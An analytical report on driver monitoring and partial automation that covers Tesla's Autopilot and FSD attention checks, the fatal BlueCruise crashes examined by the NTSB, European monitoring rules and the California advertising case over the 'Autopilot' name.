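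Checking drivers' eyes is an improvement over checking their hands, since supervising a car depends much more on the eyes. But Tesla still uses the hand check whenever the eye check is unavailable, and drivers have found ways to evade both.

Tesla's instructions about hands are inconsistent. In a 2025 copy of the US manual for the Model S, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel while using FSD. In the corresponding passage of a 2026 manual for the Model 3 in the Netherlands, Tesla tells them to remain attentive and be ready to take over. The editions are for different countries, so this doesn't prove Tesla has changed its policy. An American driver who watches the road with both hands in their lap may be breaking the written rule without any warning from the car.

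FSD uses the same limits of five strikeouts with a camera and three without. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v12.4* (2024) quotes Tesla's explanation that the suspensions are "for maximum safety and accountability". Tesla at first forgave one strikeout for each week a driver went without another. In September 2025 it cut that period to 3.5 days, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025).

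The change makes it much easier to avoid a suspension. A driver who has one strikeout every three and a half days will never reach the limit. The new rule therefore allows about 100 strikeouts a year, compared with about 50 under the old one, though few drivers will space them so evenly.

Subscribers also keep paying while they are suspended. InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man's Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* describes one such case. This gives customers a small additional reason to follow the rules, and Tesla loses no subscription income during a suspension.

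### What Tesla and Musk have told drivers

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has encouraged drivers to expect looser rules. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, he said that after looking at the safety statistics, "we will allow you to text and drive", according to TeslaMagz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows*. A month later, when an X user asked whether the latest version of FSD already permitted texting, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts pointed out that texting while driving would be illegal.

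CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) noted that Tesla would not accept liability while drivers were texting. If Tesla's data show that a driver can safely look at a phone in certain traffic, the company could take over responsibility for watching the road at those times, as the maker of a Level 3 car does. Relaxing the check while leaving that responsibility with the driver is hard to defend, because the company's best-known representative has given the driver permission to look away, yet the driver remains answerable for whatever happens next.

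Tesla has also promoted FSD to people who may find supervision especially difficult. In July 2026 it posted a video of a 93-year-old San Diego woman who uses FSD to visit family and run errands (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). In September Musk shared a video in which a 98-year-old admitted to not watching the road, according to *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice* (Lambert, 2026).

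The woman in Tesla's video said she no longer had to wait for someone to take her places. This is a considerable benefit, and an older person who would drive anyway may be safer with FSD than without it. But Brian White, a personal injury lawyer quoted by Osmonbekov, said that those who would gain most from a self-driving car "are often the ones least able to supervise one". White makes a living from crash cases, but his point is sound. Osmonbekov also cites University of Iowa research in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more often at fault in crashes at traffic signals, perhaps because of poorer vision or slower reactions. Federal investigators are examining FSD for running red lights. A cabin camera can check whether a driver's eyes are on the road, but not whether the driver would brake in time.

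### The sleeping-driver letter

On 9 September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy about Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep. NBC News had found 43 videos of such drivers in moving cars, 17 of them posted that year. Krishnamoorthi asked what NHTSA knew about the behaviour, how well it thought the cabin camera worked, and what evidence would lead it to declare the monitoring defective. His office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026) gives 30 September as the deadline for a reply. Tesla, the Transportation Department and NHTSA did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

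Forty-three videos are no basis for estimating how common sleeping at the wheel is among the 1.74 million people who use FSD, because some may be staged and people are more likely to film a sleeping driver than an alert one. But effective monitoring should make even a short nap at highway speed very difficult, so each genuine video is evidence of a failure that Tesla could investigate using the car's records.

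Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that Teslas reportedly began displaying with a 2025 software update: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." The update belongs to the same series that halved the period for forgiving strikeouts. The message encourages drivers to use FSD, which needs a supervisor, just after the car has detected that they are drowsy. Tesla could easily have written a message telling them to stop and rest. FSD may, however, make a drowsy person who is going to keep driving less likely to leave the lane. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* argues that Tesla has designed its monitoring to keep the feature running instead of keeping the driver awake.

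### Do strict checks backfire?

Tesla has a reason to keep its attention checks lenient. People pay for FSD largely because it makes driving less tiring, and every warning takes away some of that relief. Drivers get all the added convenience, but people in other cars and on foot share the risk if the checks are too lax. Those people have no say in how strict the checks are, which is a good reason not to let only Tesla and its customers decide.

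Strict checks could plausibly make people less safe, because annoyed drivers either evade them or switch the system off. Tesla reportedly made a similar argument when it shortened the period for forgiving strikeouts. According to TeslaMagz, the company said some drivers were turning FSD off to use their phones or change the music without risking a penalty, and that this was more dangerous than doing the same things with FSD on.

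Whether the argument succeeds depends on how many drivers respond in each way. Let the crash risk per mile be $c$ for someone supervising FSD properly, $a$ for someone texting with FSD on, and $b$ for someone texting while driving manually. Suppose a stricter check persuades $m$ drivers to put their phones away, while $n$ drivers switch FSD off and carry on texting. If they all drive the same distance, the stricter check reduces crashes when

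$$m(a-c) > n(b-a).$$

With invented risks of 1 for $c$, 2 for $a$ and 4 for $b$, it reduces total risk if more than two drivers put their phones away for each one who switches FSD off. Tesla could use its records to help estimate these numbers, but the explanation TeslaMagz reported covers only the drivers who switch off. The calculation would also have to include drivers who give up FSD and drive attentively. Whether that makes them safer depends on how FSD compares with an attentive human driver.

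The complaint about nagging is strongest against the steering wheel sensor, which can trigger reminders even when drivers are watching the road. Drivers also learn to satisfy the sensor, which may be why those in Mueller and colleagues' study became quicker to answer reminders but not more attentive. A system with an accurate camera can penalize drivers who look away without bothering the others, so better detection should reduce the annoyance without weaker penalties.

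Tesla could also warn people who pick up a phone while driving manually, so that they would gain much less by switching FSD off to text. The car must already be able to monitor drivers during manual driving, because the drowsiness message is an invitation to turn FSD on.

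## Whether camera-based driver monitoring prevents these crashes

Critics of Tesla's steering wheel sensor wanted a camera that tracks drivers' eyes. Ford's electric Mustang Mach-E had one. In February and March 2024, two Mach-Es running BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, and three people died. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. The NTSB's March 2026 report on the crashes is the most detailed public evidence of what eye tracking does and doesn't detect.

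### How gaze monitoring works

In the Mach-E, a small camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face. Such cameras generally use infrared light so they work at night. Software estimates which way the head and eyes are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instruments, the centre screen or the footwells. In the Mach-E, the driver is classed as attentive only when the gaze is on the windshield.

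When the driver has looked away from the windshield for five seconds, the car displays a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the warning appears there silently and the chime follows three seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration. Finally it brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

The estimate can be off by as much as 4.1 degrees. For a driver sitting 36 inches from the bottom of the windshield, that is an error of

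$$36 \times \tan 4.1^\circ \approx 2.6 \text{ inches},$$

enough to confuse the lowest part of the road view with the top of the dashboard.

This method can readily catch a driver who is staring at the floor, but it provides little evidence of whether a driver facing the road is thinking about something else. Detecting drowsiness or drunkenness requires other measurements, such as how long the eyelids stay closed, and Ford did not design the Mach-E's camera to detect either. Ford has a separate drowsiness detector, but it relies on erratic steering, so it can't work while BlueCruise is steering.

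### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph. The road was straight and lit, with a clear line of sight for 1,300 feet, which gave the Ford's driver nearly 12 seconds to react. He was following directions on the car's centre screen to a charging station.

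The car saved a record of his gaze for the last five seconds. The distances below assume a constant speed.

| Time before impact | Where he looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 seconds | Centre screen | 1.4 seconds | 548 feet |
| 3.6 seconds | Road | 0.4 seconds | 394 feet |
| 3.2 seconds | Centre screen | 1.6 seconds | 351 feet |
| 1.6 seconds | Road | 0.4 seconds | 175 feet |
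| 1.2 seconds | Centre screen | 1.0 second | 131 feet |
| 0.2 seconds | Road | 0.2 seconds | 22 feet |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total. The car gave no alert during this time and classified him as attentive, because a 0.2-second forward glance reset the five-second timer. Under that rule, a driver who glanced up for 0.2 seconds just before each alert was due could look away for about 96% of a trip without a warning.

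A driver who only glances at the road can easily miss a stopped car. In one laboratory study that the NTSB cites, only 1% of the road scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards.

The car had also given two audible warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, so the timer doesn't fully explain the crash. Each warning came after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. At the second, the Honda was about 880 feet ahead and already in his line of sight. A driver at that speed who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly can stop within about 430 feet, so he had roughly twice the distance he needed. The alerts did not escalate, so he evidently looked up and then went back to the screen.

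He may not have been able to tell much from that look. At night, the main clue that a car ahead has stopped is that it grows larger in the driver's view. A car of width $W$, which the driver will reach in time $T$ at speed $v$, fills an angle of about $W/vT$. That angle grows at the rate

$$\frac{W}{vT^2}.$$

Eight seconds before impact, the Honda's apparent size was therefore growing at only a sixteenth of the rate it would reach two seconds before impact. A driver can look up when the chime sounds, see a vehicle that seems to be moving normally, and look down again. The monitoring required only a glance, but it probably had to keep the driver watching for several seconds to prevent this crash.

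He deserves blame for returning to the screen after two warnings. But each of his last three looks at it was shorter than the two-second limit in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices, and the car stayed silent. Drivers who hear nothing from a system that is supposed to check their attention may reasonably think they are attentive enough.

### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a Mach-E on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit a Hyundai Elantra that had stopped in the left lane behind a broken-down Toyota Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died, one while standing outside and the other apparently while getting out. The Mach-E was travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

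The car's monitoring system recorded the driver as looking through the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph that the camera took two seconds before impact shows her forearms resting on the steering wheel and her left hand holding a dark object that looks like a phone. The object is near the top of the wheel and mostly out of the picture.

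Investigators tested whether the camera system could misclassify looking at a phone as looking at the road. In November 2024, at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, they put a stand-in driver in a parked Mach-E and matched the position in the photograph. He looked in turn at markers on and just below the windshield and at a six-inch phone, held first horizontally and then vertically. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone, the system correctly classified him as looking at the instruments.

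This is because the camera estimates the direction of a driver's gaze, and a phone propped above the wheel lies in almost the same direction as the road. The camera was on the steering column and couldn't see most of the phone.

The test used only one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash. It shows that the error can happen but not how often, and it does not prove that she was using a phone. Her records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, and investigators never got access to the device, so the NTSB calls phone use only "likely". She had received an alert for looking away 26 seconds before impact. If she then raised the phone to avoid another alert, the first one led her to work around the camera rather than watch the road.

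Even an attentive driver would have had less time here than in San Antonio. The road's curve and crest limited the view to about 524 feet, or five seconds at the Ford's speed. Another car blocked part of that view until it swerved around the Elantra. At the 45 mph limit, she would have had 7.9 seconds over the same distance.

### Alcohol and Ford's response

Even if a camera had detected the Philadelphia driver's phone use, she would still have been driving drunk. The NTSB used hospital tests to estimate that her blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, around twice the legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, which may have made her impairment worse.

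In 2021, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require technology to prevent impaired driving in all new cars, with a final rule due by November 2024. NHTSA missed the deadline. It later planned to finish analysing public comments by November 2026, but set no date for the rule.

Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to ArcaMax. She called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents" and said Ford would seriously consider the recommendations. Citing alcohol to defend the monitoring is misleading, because in San Antonio the driver with a very high alcohol level was in the stopped Honda. Police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver, although nobody tested his blood.

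The monitoring largely worked as Ford had designed it, and the NTSB criticized the design. In letters sent on 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make the systems in its new vehicles warn drivers about repeated short glances away, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object between them and the road, and alert them early enough to minimize the time their eyes are off the road. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation. These changes would not apply to Mach-Es already on the road.

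CBT News reported that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending and that the NTSB believed both crashes would have happened even with an updated version of the system. That conclusion is not among the 20 findings the NTSB published.

### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Even if Ford stopped quick glances from resetting the timer and made the camera recognize every phone, some drivers would still look straight at an obstacle and hit it.

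*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) showed on a test track that drivers can watch the road and still crash. Drivers supervised very reliable automation for about half an hour. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Some had received explicit instructions about the system's limitations.

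The researchers concluded that these drivers had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn et al., 2021) analysed how drivers responded in the same kind of test. Only those who reported high trust in the automation crashed, and requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference.

The 28% figure may not apply directly to public roads, because people on a test track may assume that nobody would let them come to harm, and a driver might sensibly decide to run over a garbage bag. Nearly three quarters of the drivers avoided the object, which they could hardly have done while looking at a phone, so watching the road is necessary even if it isn't always enough.

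*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested mental distraction more directly in a simulator. Drivers took over from automation while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or performing a memory task. The mental tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car than the situation they encountered. Manoeuvres were longer and more variable when drivers encountered pedestrians than when they encountered a crash scene.

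This is mildly reassuring about talking to a passenger. It is much weaker evidence about a commuter whose mind has wandered after months without a failure, because someone in a simulator has been given a task and expects something to happen. The experiment also shows how hard it would be to build a monitor for mental distraction. The researchers measured heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity, but these signals varied with the tasks less consistently than an alarm would require. Fitting brain sensors to every driver would also be impractical.

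A car's behaviour may do more than a camera to correct drivers' false expectations. The NTSB cites research on systems that share the steering with the driver and hold the lane a little less precisely. Drivers notice the imperfection and stay more involved. This only works if they keep their hands on the wheel, so it conflicts with the main attraction of BlueCruise, which is hands-free driving.

### Does monitoring reduce crashes?

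Nobody appears to have published a good comparison of crash rates between cars that monitor drivers' eyes and otherwise similar cars that don't. The evidence for monitoring comes from how drivers behave and from ratings of the systems' design.

Drivers clearly respond to reminders right away. In Mueller and colleagues' month-long study of Autopilot, drivers received a first-stage reminder to hold the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about 3,800 reminders over 12,161 miles. They almost always complied before the car shut Autosteer off, and only 16 of these shutoffs, called strikeouts, occurred.

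In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same study, that drivers learn the sequence of warnings and do other things between them. The study tested a steering wheel sensor, and drivers find it harder to satisfy a camera without looking up. But a 0.2-second glance and a phone held above the wheel gave Ford drivers similar opportunities to do other things.

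IIHS rates the safeguards themselves. Among other things, it tests whether a system accurately tracks the driver's eyes and head, detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and can be fooled by a weight on the steering wheel. In its first ratings, published in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, including Autopilot, FSD Beta and BlueCruise. Only one, from Lexus, was rated acceptable, and none was rated good.

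Consumer Reports also rates these systems and has sometimes reached different conclusions from IIHS about the same cars. The NTSB says both organizations rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors, though in IIHS's case that is not high praise. A good rating would show that a system resists known tricks and responds quickly, but not how many crashes it prevents.

The closest crash-rate study, *Convenience or Safety System?* (Cicchino, 2024), from IIHS, examined partial automation in general. It compared BMWs and Nissan Rogues that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. It found no lower crash rate with partial automation after adjusting for other differences. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result is weak evidence about modern eye tracking. It does suggest that partial automation may have no large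 safety benefit for weak monitoring to undermine or for stricter monitoring to put at risk.

Homendy uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but leaves lane centring off, "because I know my own limitations: I will get distracted."

### European rules and the American gap

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their safety ratings, has specific tests for driver monitoring. A car seeking a top rating must respond to these kinds of distraction:

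- **One long look away:** the car must warn the driver after three seconds, compared with five in the Mach-E.
- **Repeated short looks:** the car must detect a total of ten seconds of looking away within thirty. Only a full two seconds of looking at the road resets the count.
- **Phone use:** the car must detect a phone held in the upper parts of the steering wheel, among other positions.

The phone test describes what probably happened in Philadelphia. The European test's effect in San Antonio is less clear. The three-second limit would have brought the last alert forward by two to five seconds, to between 10 and 13 seconds before impact. The driver's two longest looks away added up to at least ten seconds, so the rule on repeated looks might also have applied. But if he watched the road for two seconds after the final alert, the count would have restarted, and the four seconds he then spent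 looking at the screen would not have triggered another warning before he reached the Honda.

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but European law also requires some driver monitoring. Since July 2026, every new car in the European Union has needed a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, including during manual driving. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, applies specifically to assistance systems like Autopilot. In countries that apply it, the car must check whether the driver is disengaged and, if so, escalate its warnings.

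The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, so manufacturers decide how long a driver may look away. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop a standard together. According to NHTSA, SAE showed little interest. NHTSA continued its own research and presented early results in November 2025, but has not proposed a rule. Homendy pointed out that an American car can earn a five-star government safety rating without any collision-prevention technology.

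A standard would also help with a commercial problem. Strict alerts annoy customers, so a company that adopts them alone may lose sales to a more lenient competitor. Under a standard, its competitors would have to meet the same limit.

### Who may use the recordings

A camera that checks attention also produces evidence about the driver. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road", but his statement conflicts with the gaze data. Similar data could clear a driver whom police wrongly suspect of using a phone.

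The Mach-E stores very little data in the car. It saves data only after a trigger such as a crash or sudden braking, and then keeps one photograph and the gaze data from five seconds before the event to one second after. Ford also collects data wirelessly. One programme records speed, location and alerts every second on approved highways, and another tracks changes in gaze and alert status in a random selection of cars. Ford removes identifying details when it uses the data for testing, but it can link the data to a particular car for an investigation.

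Drivers must agree to share data before they first use BlueCruise, although owners can opt out later and keep the feature. Not everyone the camera films gets these choices. The Philadelphia driver was driving a car registered to someone else and may never have seen the consent screen.

American law gives limited privacy protection to images from driver-monitoring cameras. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's crash recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access the data, with exceptions that include federal safety investigations. But the federal definition of a crash recorder excludes audio and video, so the Act does not clearly protect a photograph of the driver's face.

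EU Regulation 2019/2144 requires distraction-warning systems to delete their data immediately after processing and bars them from giving it to third parties. These rules protect drivers from insurers and employers who might want the data. If applied strictly, they could also leave investigators without the kind of gaze record that explained the San Antonio crash.

A log of alerts would be a reasonable compromise, since it reveals far less than video from inside the car. Investigators knew about the San Antonio driver's two warnings only because his car was in Ford's random selection. The NTSB now wants every new car with partial automation to record driver alerts, among other data. Investigators could then find out whether a car had warned its driver.

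### Which crashes better monitoring could prevent

Monitoring is most likely to prevent a crash when the driver looks away for several seconds, an alert brings their eyes back, and they still have time to understand the danger and act. Some of the crashes described so far fit that pattern much better than others.

| Crash | What better monitoring might have done | Other measures that might have helped |
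|---|---|---|
| Key Largo, 2019 | Sounded an alarm while the driver reached for his phone | Blocking Autopilot on that road; automatic braking |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Interrupted the phone game before the car left its lane | Better lane tracking; a working crash cushion |
| Culver City, 2018 | Warned the driver, if he was looking down | Automatic braking for stationary vehicles |
| Williston, 2016, and Delray Beach, 2019 | Unclear, since nobody knows where the drivers were looking | Limiting Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic; braking for crossing trucks |
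| San Antonio, 2024 | Kept warning the driver until he watched the road for longer | Automatic braking at highway speed |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Detected the phone, and perhaps the alcohol | A lower speed; automatic braking |

Automatic braking has an advantage over any alert because it doesn't need the driver to respond. The evidence for it is also much stronger. Homendy cites an IIHS finding that rear-end crashes fell by 50% in cars with both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

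The Fords had both, but neither prevented these crashes. In Philadelphia, the car's sensors detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence level of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. The car would brake only at level 5.

A 2024 NHTSA rule sets a higher standard, which most new cars must meet by September 2029. They must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, in daylight or darkness. Between 62 and about 90 mph, they must brake but don't have to stop in time. The NTSB estimates that a car able to stop from 62 mph would need to start braking about 146 feet away. If the San Antonio Ford had braked equally hard from that distance, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. In one study of rear-end crashes, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at the higher speed and below 1% at the lower one.

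In Philadelphia, BlueCruise let the driver travel at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. At the speed limit, the car would have been within the speed range where the new rule requires it to avoid the collision completely. Ford offers a version of cruise control that follows posted limits, but drivers don't have to use it with BlueCruise, and they can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB recommended that Ford reduce that margin and stop drivers from switching off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on. Both changes would protect people outside the car even if the driver ignored every alert.

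Both Fords were on highways that Ford had approved for hands-free driving, so restricting the system to suitable roads would not have helped. That restriction could have helped a great deal in Williston, Delray Beach and Key Largo, where Autopilot was running on roads with crossing traffic or a stop sign ahead.

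## Where Autopilot could be used and what its name suggested

In its 2016 manual for the Model S, Tesla told owners to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could engage it on any road with adequate lane markings. Tesla also named the system Autopilot and promoted it with a video of a car that seemed to need no driver. Where the system worked and how Tesla presented it could both affect how much people relied on the car, long before any attention alert sounded.

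### A road limit that Tesla left to drivers

A limited-access road has entry and exit ramps instead of junctions and driveways, so no traffic crosses it. That made it a sensible operational design domain for Autopilot, which could not reliably detect crossing vehicles.

In its report on the Williston crash, the NTSB distinguished hard constraints, which the software imposes, from soft constraints, which the maker only puts in writing. The seat belt requirement was a hard constraint, since Autopilot would not engage unless the driver had latched the belt. The limit on which roads Autopilot could be used on was a soft constraint, stated in a ten-page section of the manual with 16 warnings and four cautions. Even a careful reader might have misunderstood this limit, because one warning allowed "highways and limited-access roads", which could include any highway, while another passage specified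 highways with ramps.

Tesla's software limited Autopilot's speed by road type, but it allowed higher speeds on a road where trucks could cross in front of the car. The Williston driver spent much of his last trip on State Road 24, which has no centre divider. The software classed that road as "non-preferred" and limited Autopilot to 5 mph over the speed limit. He then turned onto US-27A, a divided highway with junctions, businesses and private driveways, where 84 crashes had occurred in five years along a ten-mile stretch. The software classed that road as "preferred" and would have let Autopilot go up to 90 mph.

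### How map-based limits work

To limit automated steering to certain types of road, a car compares its GPS position with a digital map that records each road's type. The driver can turn the feature on only if the maker has approved the type of road the car is on. Near the end of an approved stretch, the car has to hand back control early enough for the driver to take over safely.

Tesla already had most of what it needed to block Autopilot on certain types of road, although maps go out of date and a small GPS error can place a car on a highway when it is on the street alongside. The NTSB found that Autopilot used GPS, commercial road data and camera readings of speed signs to determine the type of road and its speed limit. Tesla used this information to cap the car's speed and, after the Williston crash, to adjust the timing of its alerts. A speed cap is a much weaker limit than a block,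 because the driver can override it with the accelerator, as the Key Largo driver did.

Some of Tesla's rivals were stricter about where drivers could use their systems. General Motors, which introduced Super Cruise on a Cadillac in 2017, restricts it to roads the company has mapped. Ford allows hands-free driving with BlueCruise only on approved highways. Both systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which gave the companies an extra reason to limit where they could be used.

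Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on almost any road, which mattered more because the company's checks on driver attention were also weak. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because of this combination. Drivers who can use a system almost anywhere will meet more situations it can't handle, so the maker has more reason to make sure they are watching.

### What the NTSB recommended

In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla add safeguards to their Level 2 systems that would restrict their use to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had added these safeguards.

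Four years later, Tesla was still the only one of the six that had not officially responded, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. NTSB chair Homendy wrote to Musk about it in October 2021. She objected that Tesla was giving customers FSD to test on public roads "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" that had allowed three fatal crashes, as Krisher reported in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021).

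One of those crashes was in Delray Beach, on a road that was also outside Autopilot's operational design domain, according to the findings reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The NTSB had asked NHTSA to evaluate whether letting drivers use Autopilot outside that domain posed an unreasonable risk, a request NHTSA (2020) quotes in its reply. The board again called for better oversight of such systems in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*. Tesla did not have to comply with the board's recommendations, and its 2023 recall did not block Autopilot on any roads.

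### Should the driver decide where to use it?

Tesla's argument for letting drivers choose when to use Autopilot also applies to where they use it. A Level 2 driver is already responsible for watching the road, so they can also judge whether the road is suitable. This argument has some merit, because a driver can see fog, roadworks or a crowd leaving a football match, which a map may not show. A driver who is really supervising will also brake for a crossing truck whether or not Autosteer is on.

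A carmaker can use a map to block the system on roads it can't handle and still let drivers decide when to use it on the others. To make the whole choice well themselves, drivers would have to know what the car might fail to detect, and Tesla knew far more about that than they did. Tesla already restricted drivers' choices by requiring them to wear a seat belt to use Autopilot.

IIHS told federal regulators in 2016 that driving automation should enforce its own limits "rather than relying on users to do so". With a strict limit, some tired drivers on rural roads would lose a system that helps them stay in their lane. That seems a reasonable tradeoff when the same system may drive them into the side of a truck. In the Key Largo case, a federal judge let jurors consider whether the lack of a road limit was a design defect, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial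 over Autopilot Defects*.

### What people think "Autopilot" means

NHTSA also criticized the name "Autopilot", concluding that it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control" and may lead people to trust the system too much. It noted that other manufacturers generally use words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which suggest that the driver and the car work together. But a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website lists Volvo's Pilot Assist alongside Autopilot among names that can confuse the public.

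The best evidence on the name comes from a 2018 telephone survey reported in *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020). Interviewers asked a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers about two names each, chosen at random from five Level 2 system names. They did not mention the makers or explain what the systems did. For each name, they asked whether it would be safe to do various things while using the system.

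People asked about the name "Autopilot" gave the most permissive answers for every behaviour. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of them thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be fine, compared with 3% for the others. About 800 people answered questions about each name, so a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. One of the other names was Nissan's ProPilot Assist, so "pilot" is apparently less misleading when "assist" follows it.

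The survey measured first impressions, mostly among people who had never driven a car with such a system. Tesla owners also see warnings and learn from using the car, but an experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety gives some reason to doubt that this would correct a false impression. Researchers gave 90 drivers brief training on a real Level 2 system with an invented name, then had them drive it. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* reports that many of the differences in participants' understanding of the system and confidence in it persisted after the drive, and some grew. The participants received training as well as a name, so the result concerns early information in general.

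### The video and Musk's claims

Tesla's marketing went further than the name. In a 2016 video, Tesla used a caption to tell viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons" and isn't doing anything. The car then appears to drive itself, but as Marquette University Law School notes, it later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. The caption is worse than an exaggeration of what the car could do, because it presents the driver, whom Tesla was relying on to prevent crashes, as a legal formality.

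In 2016 Musk called self-driving "basically a solved problem" and claimed that Autopilot probably drove better than a person. He also predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

Judges have not always read such statements as a promise that the car could do without a driver. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against investors who had sued over Musk's claims. The court noted Tesla's statement that the technology needed a "fully attentive driver", and it understood Musk to mean that drivers were safer with the technology than without it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). That reading is fair for some of his remarks but hard to apply to the video.

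### California's advertising case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, began investigating Tesla's advertising in 2021. It accused the company of misleading the public with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a line on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

Tesla argued that the line described what it intended for the future. It also said that an order to stop using the names would infringe its right to free speech, according to WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe*.

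After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge ruled against Tesla on both names. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge found that "Autopilot" was ambiguous and that Tesla had used the ambiguity to mislead. A reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot did not need the driver's constant, undivided attention. The judge considered consumer surveys as well as the advertisements.

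The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided any suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

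In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, Tesla asked the Superior Court of California to overturn the DMV's decision, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, and the case appears to be unresolved. Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars needed a human at the wheel. It also notes that the department had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014. The delay reflects badly on the DMV, but it doesn't make the name any clearer. A poll by Tesla's own expert casts doubt on the company's claim about confusion. It found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. However, Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla's marketing, and "partly confused" could include many harmless misunderstandings.

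### The Mendoza ruling

The DMV had to show that Tesla's advertising was misleading, but a family suing for fraud over a death generally has to connect a false statement to the person who died. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered this requirement in *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), a lawsuit over the death of a driver named Mendoza, whose Model S had hit a fire truck. Tesla had asked him to dismiss the claims based on the complaint alone, before either side had proved anything. He allowed the misrepresentation claims to proceed.

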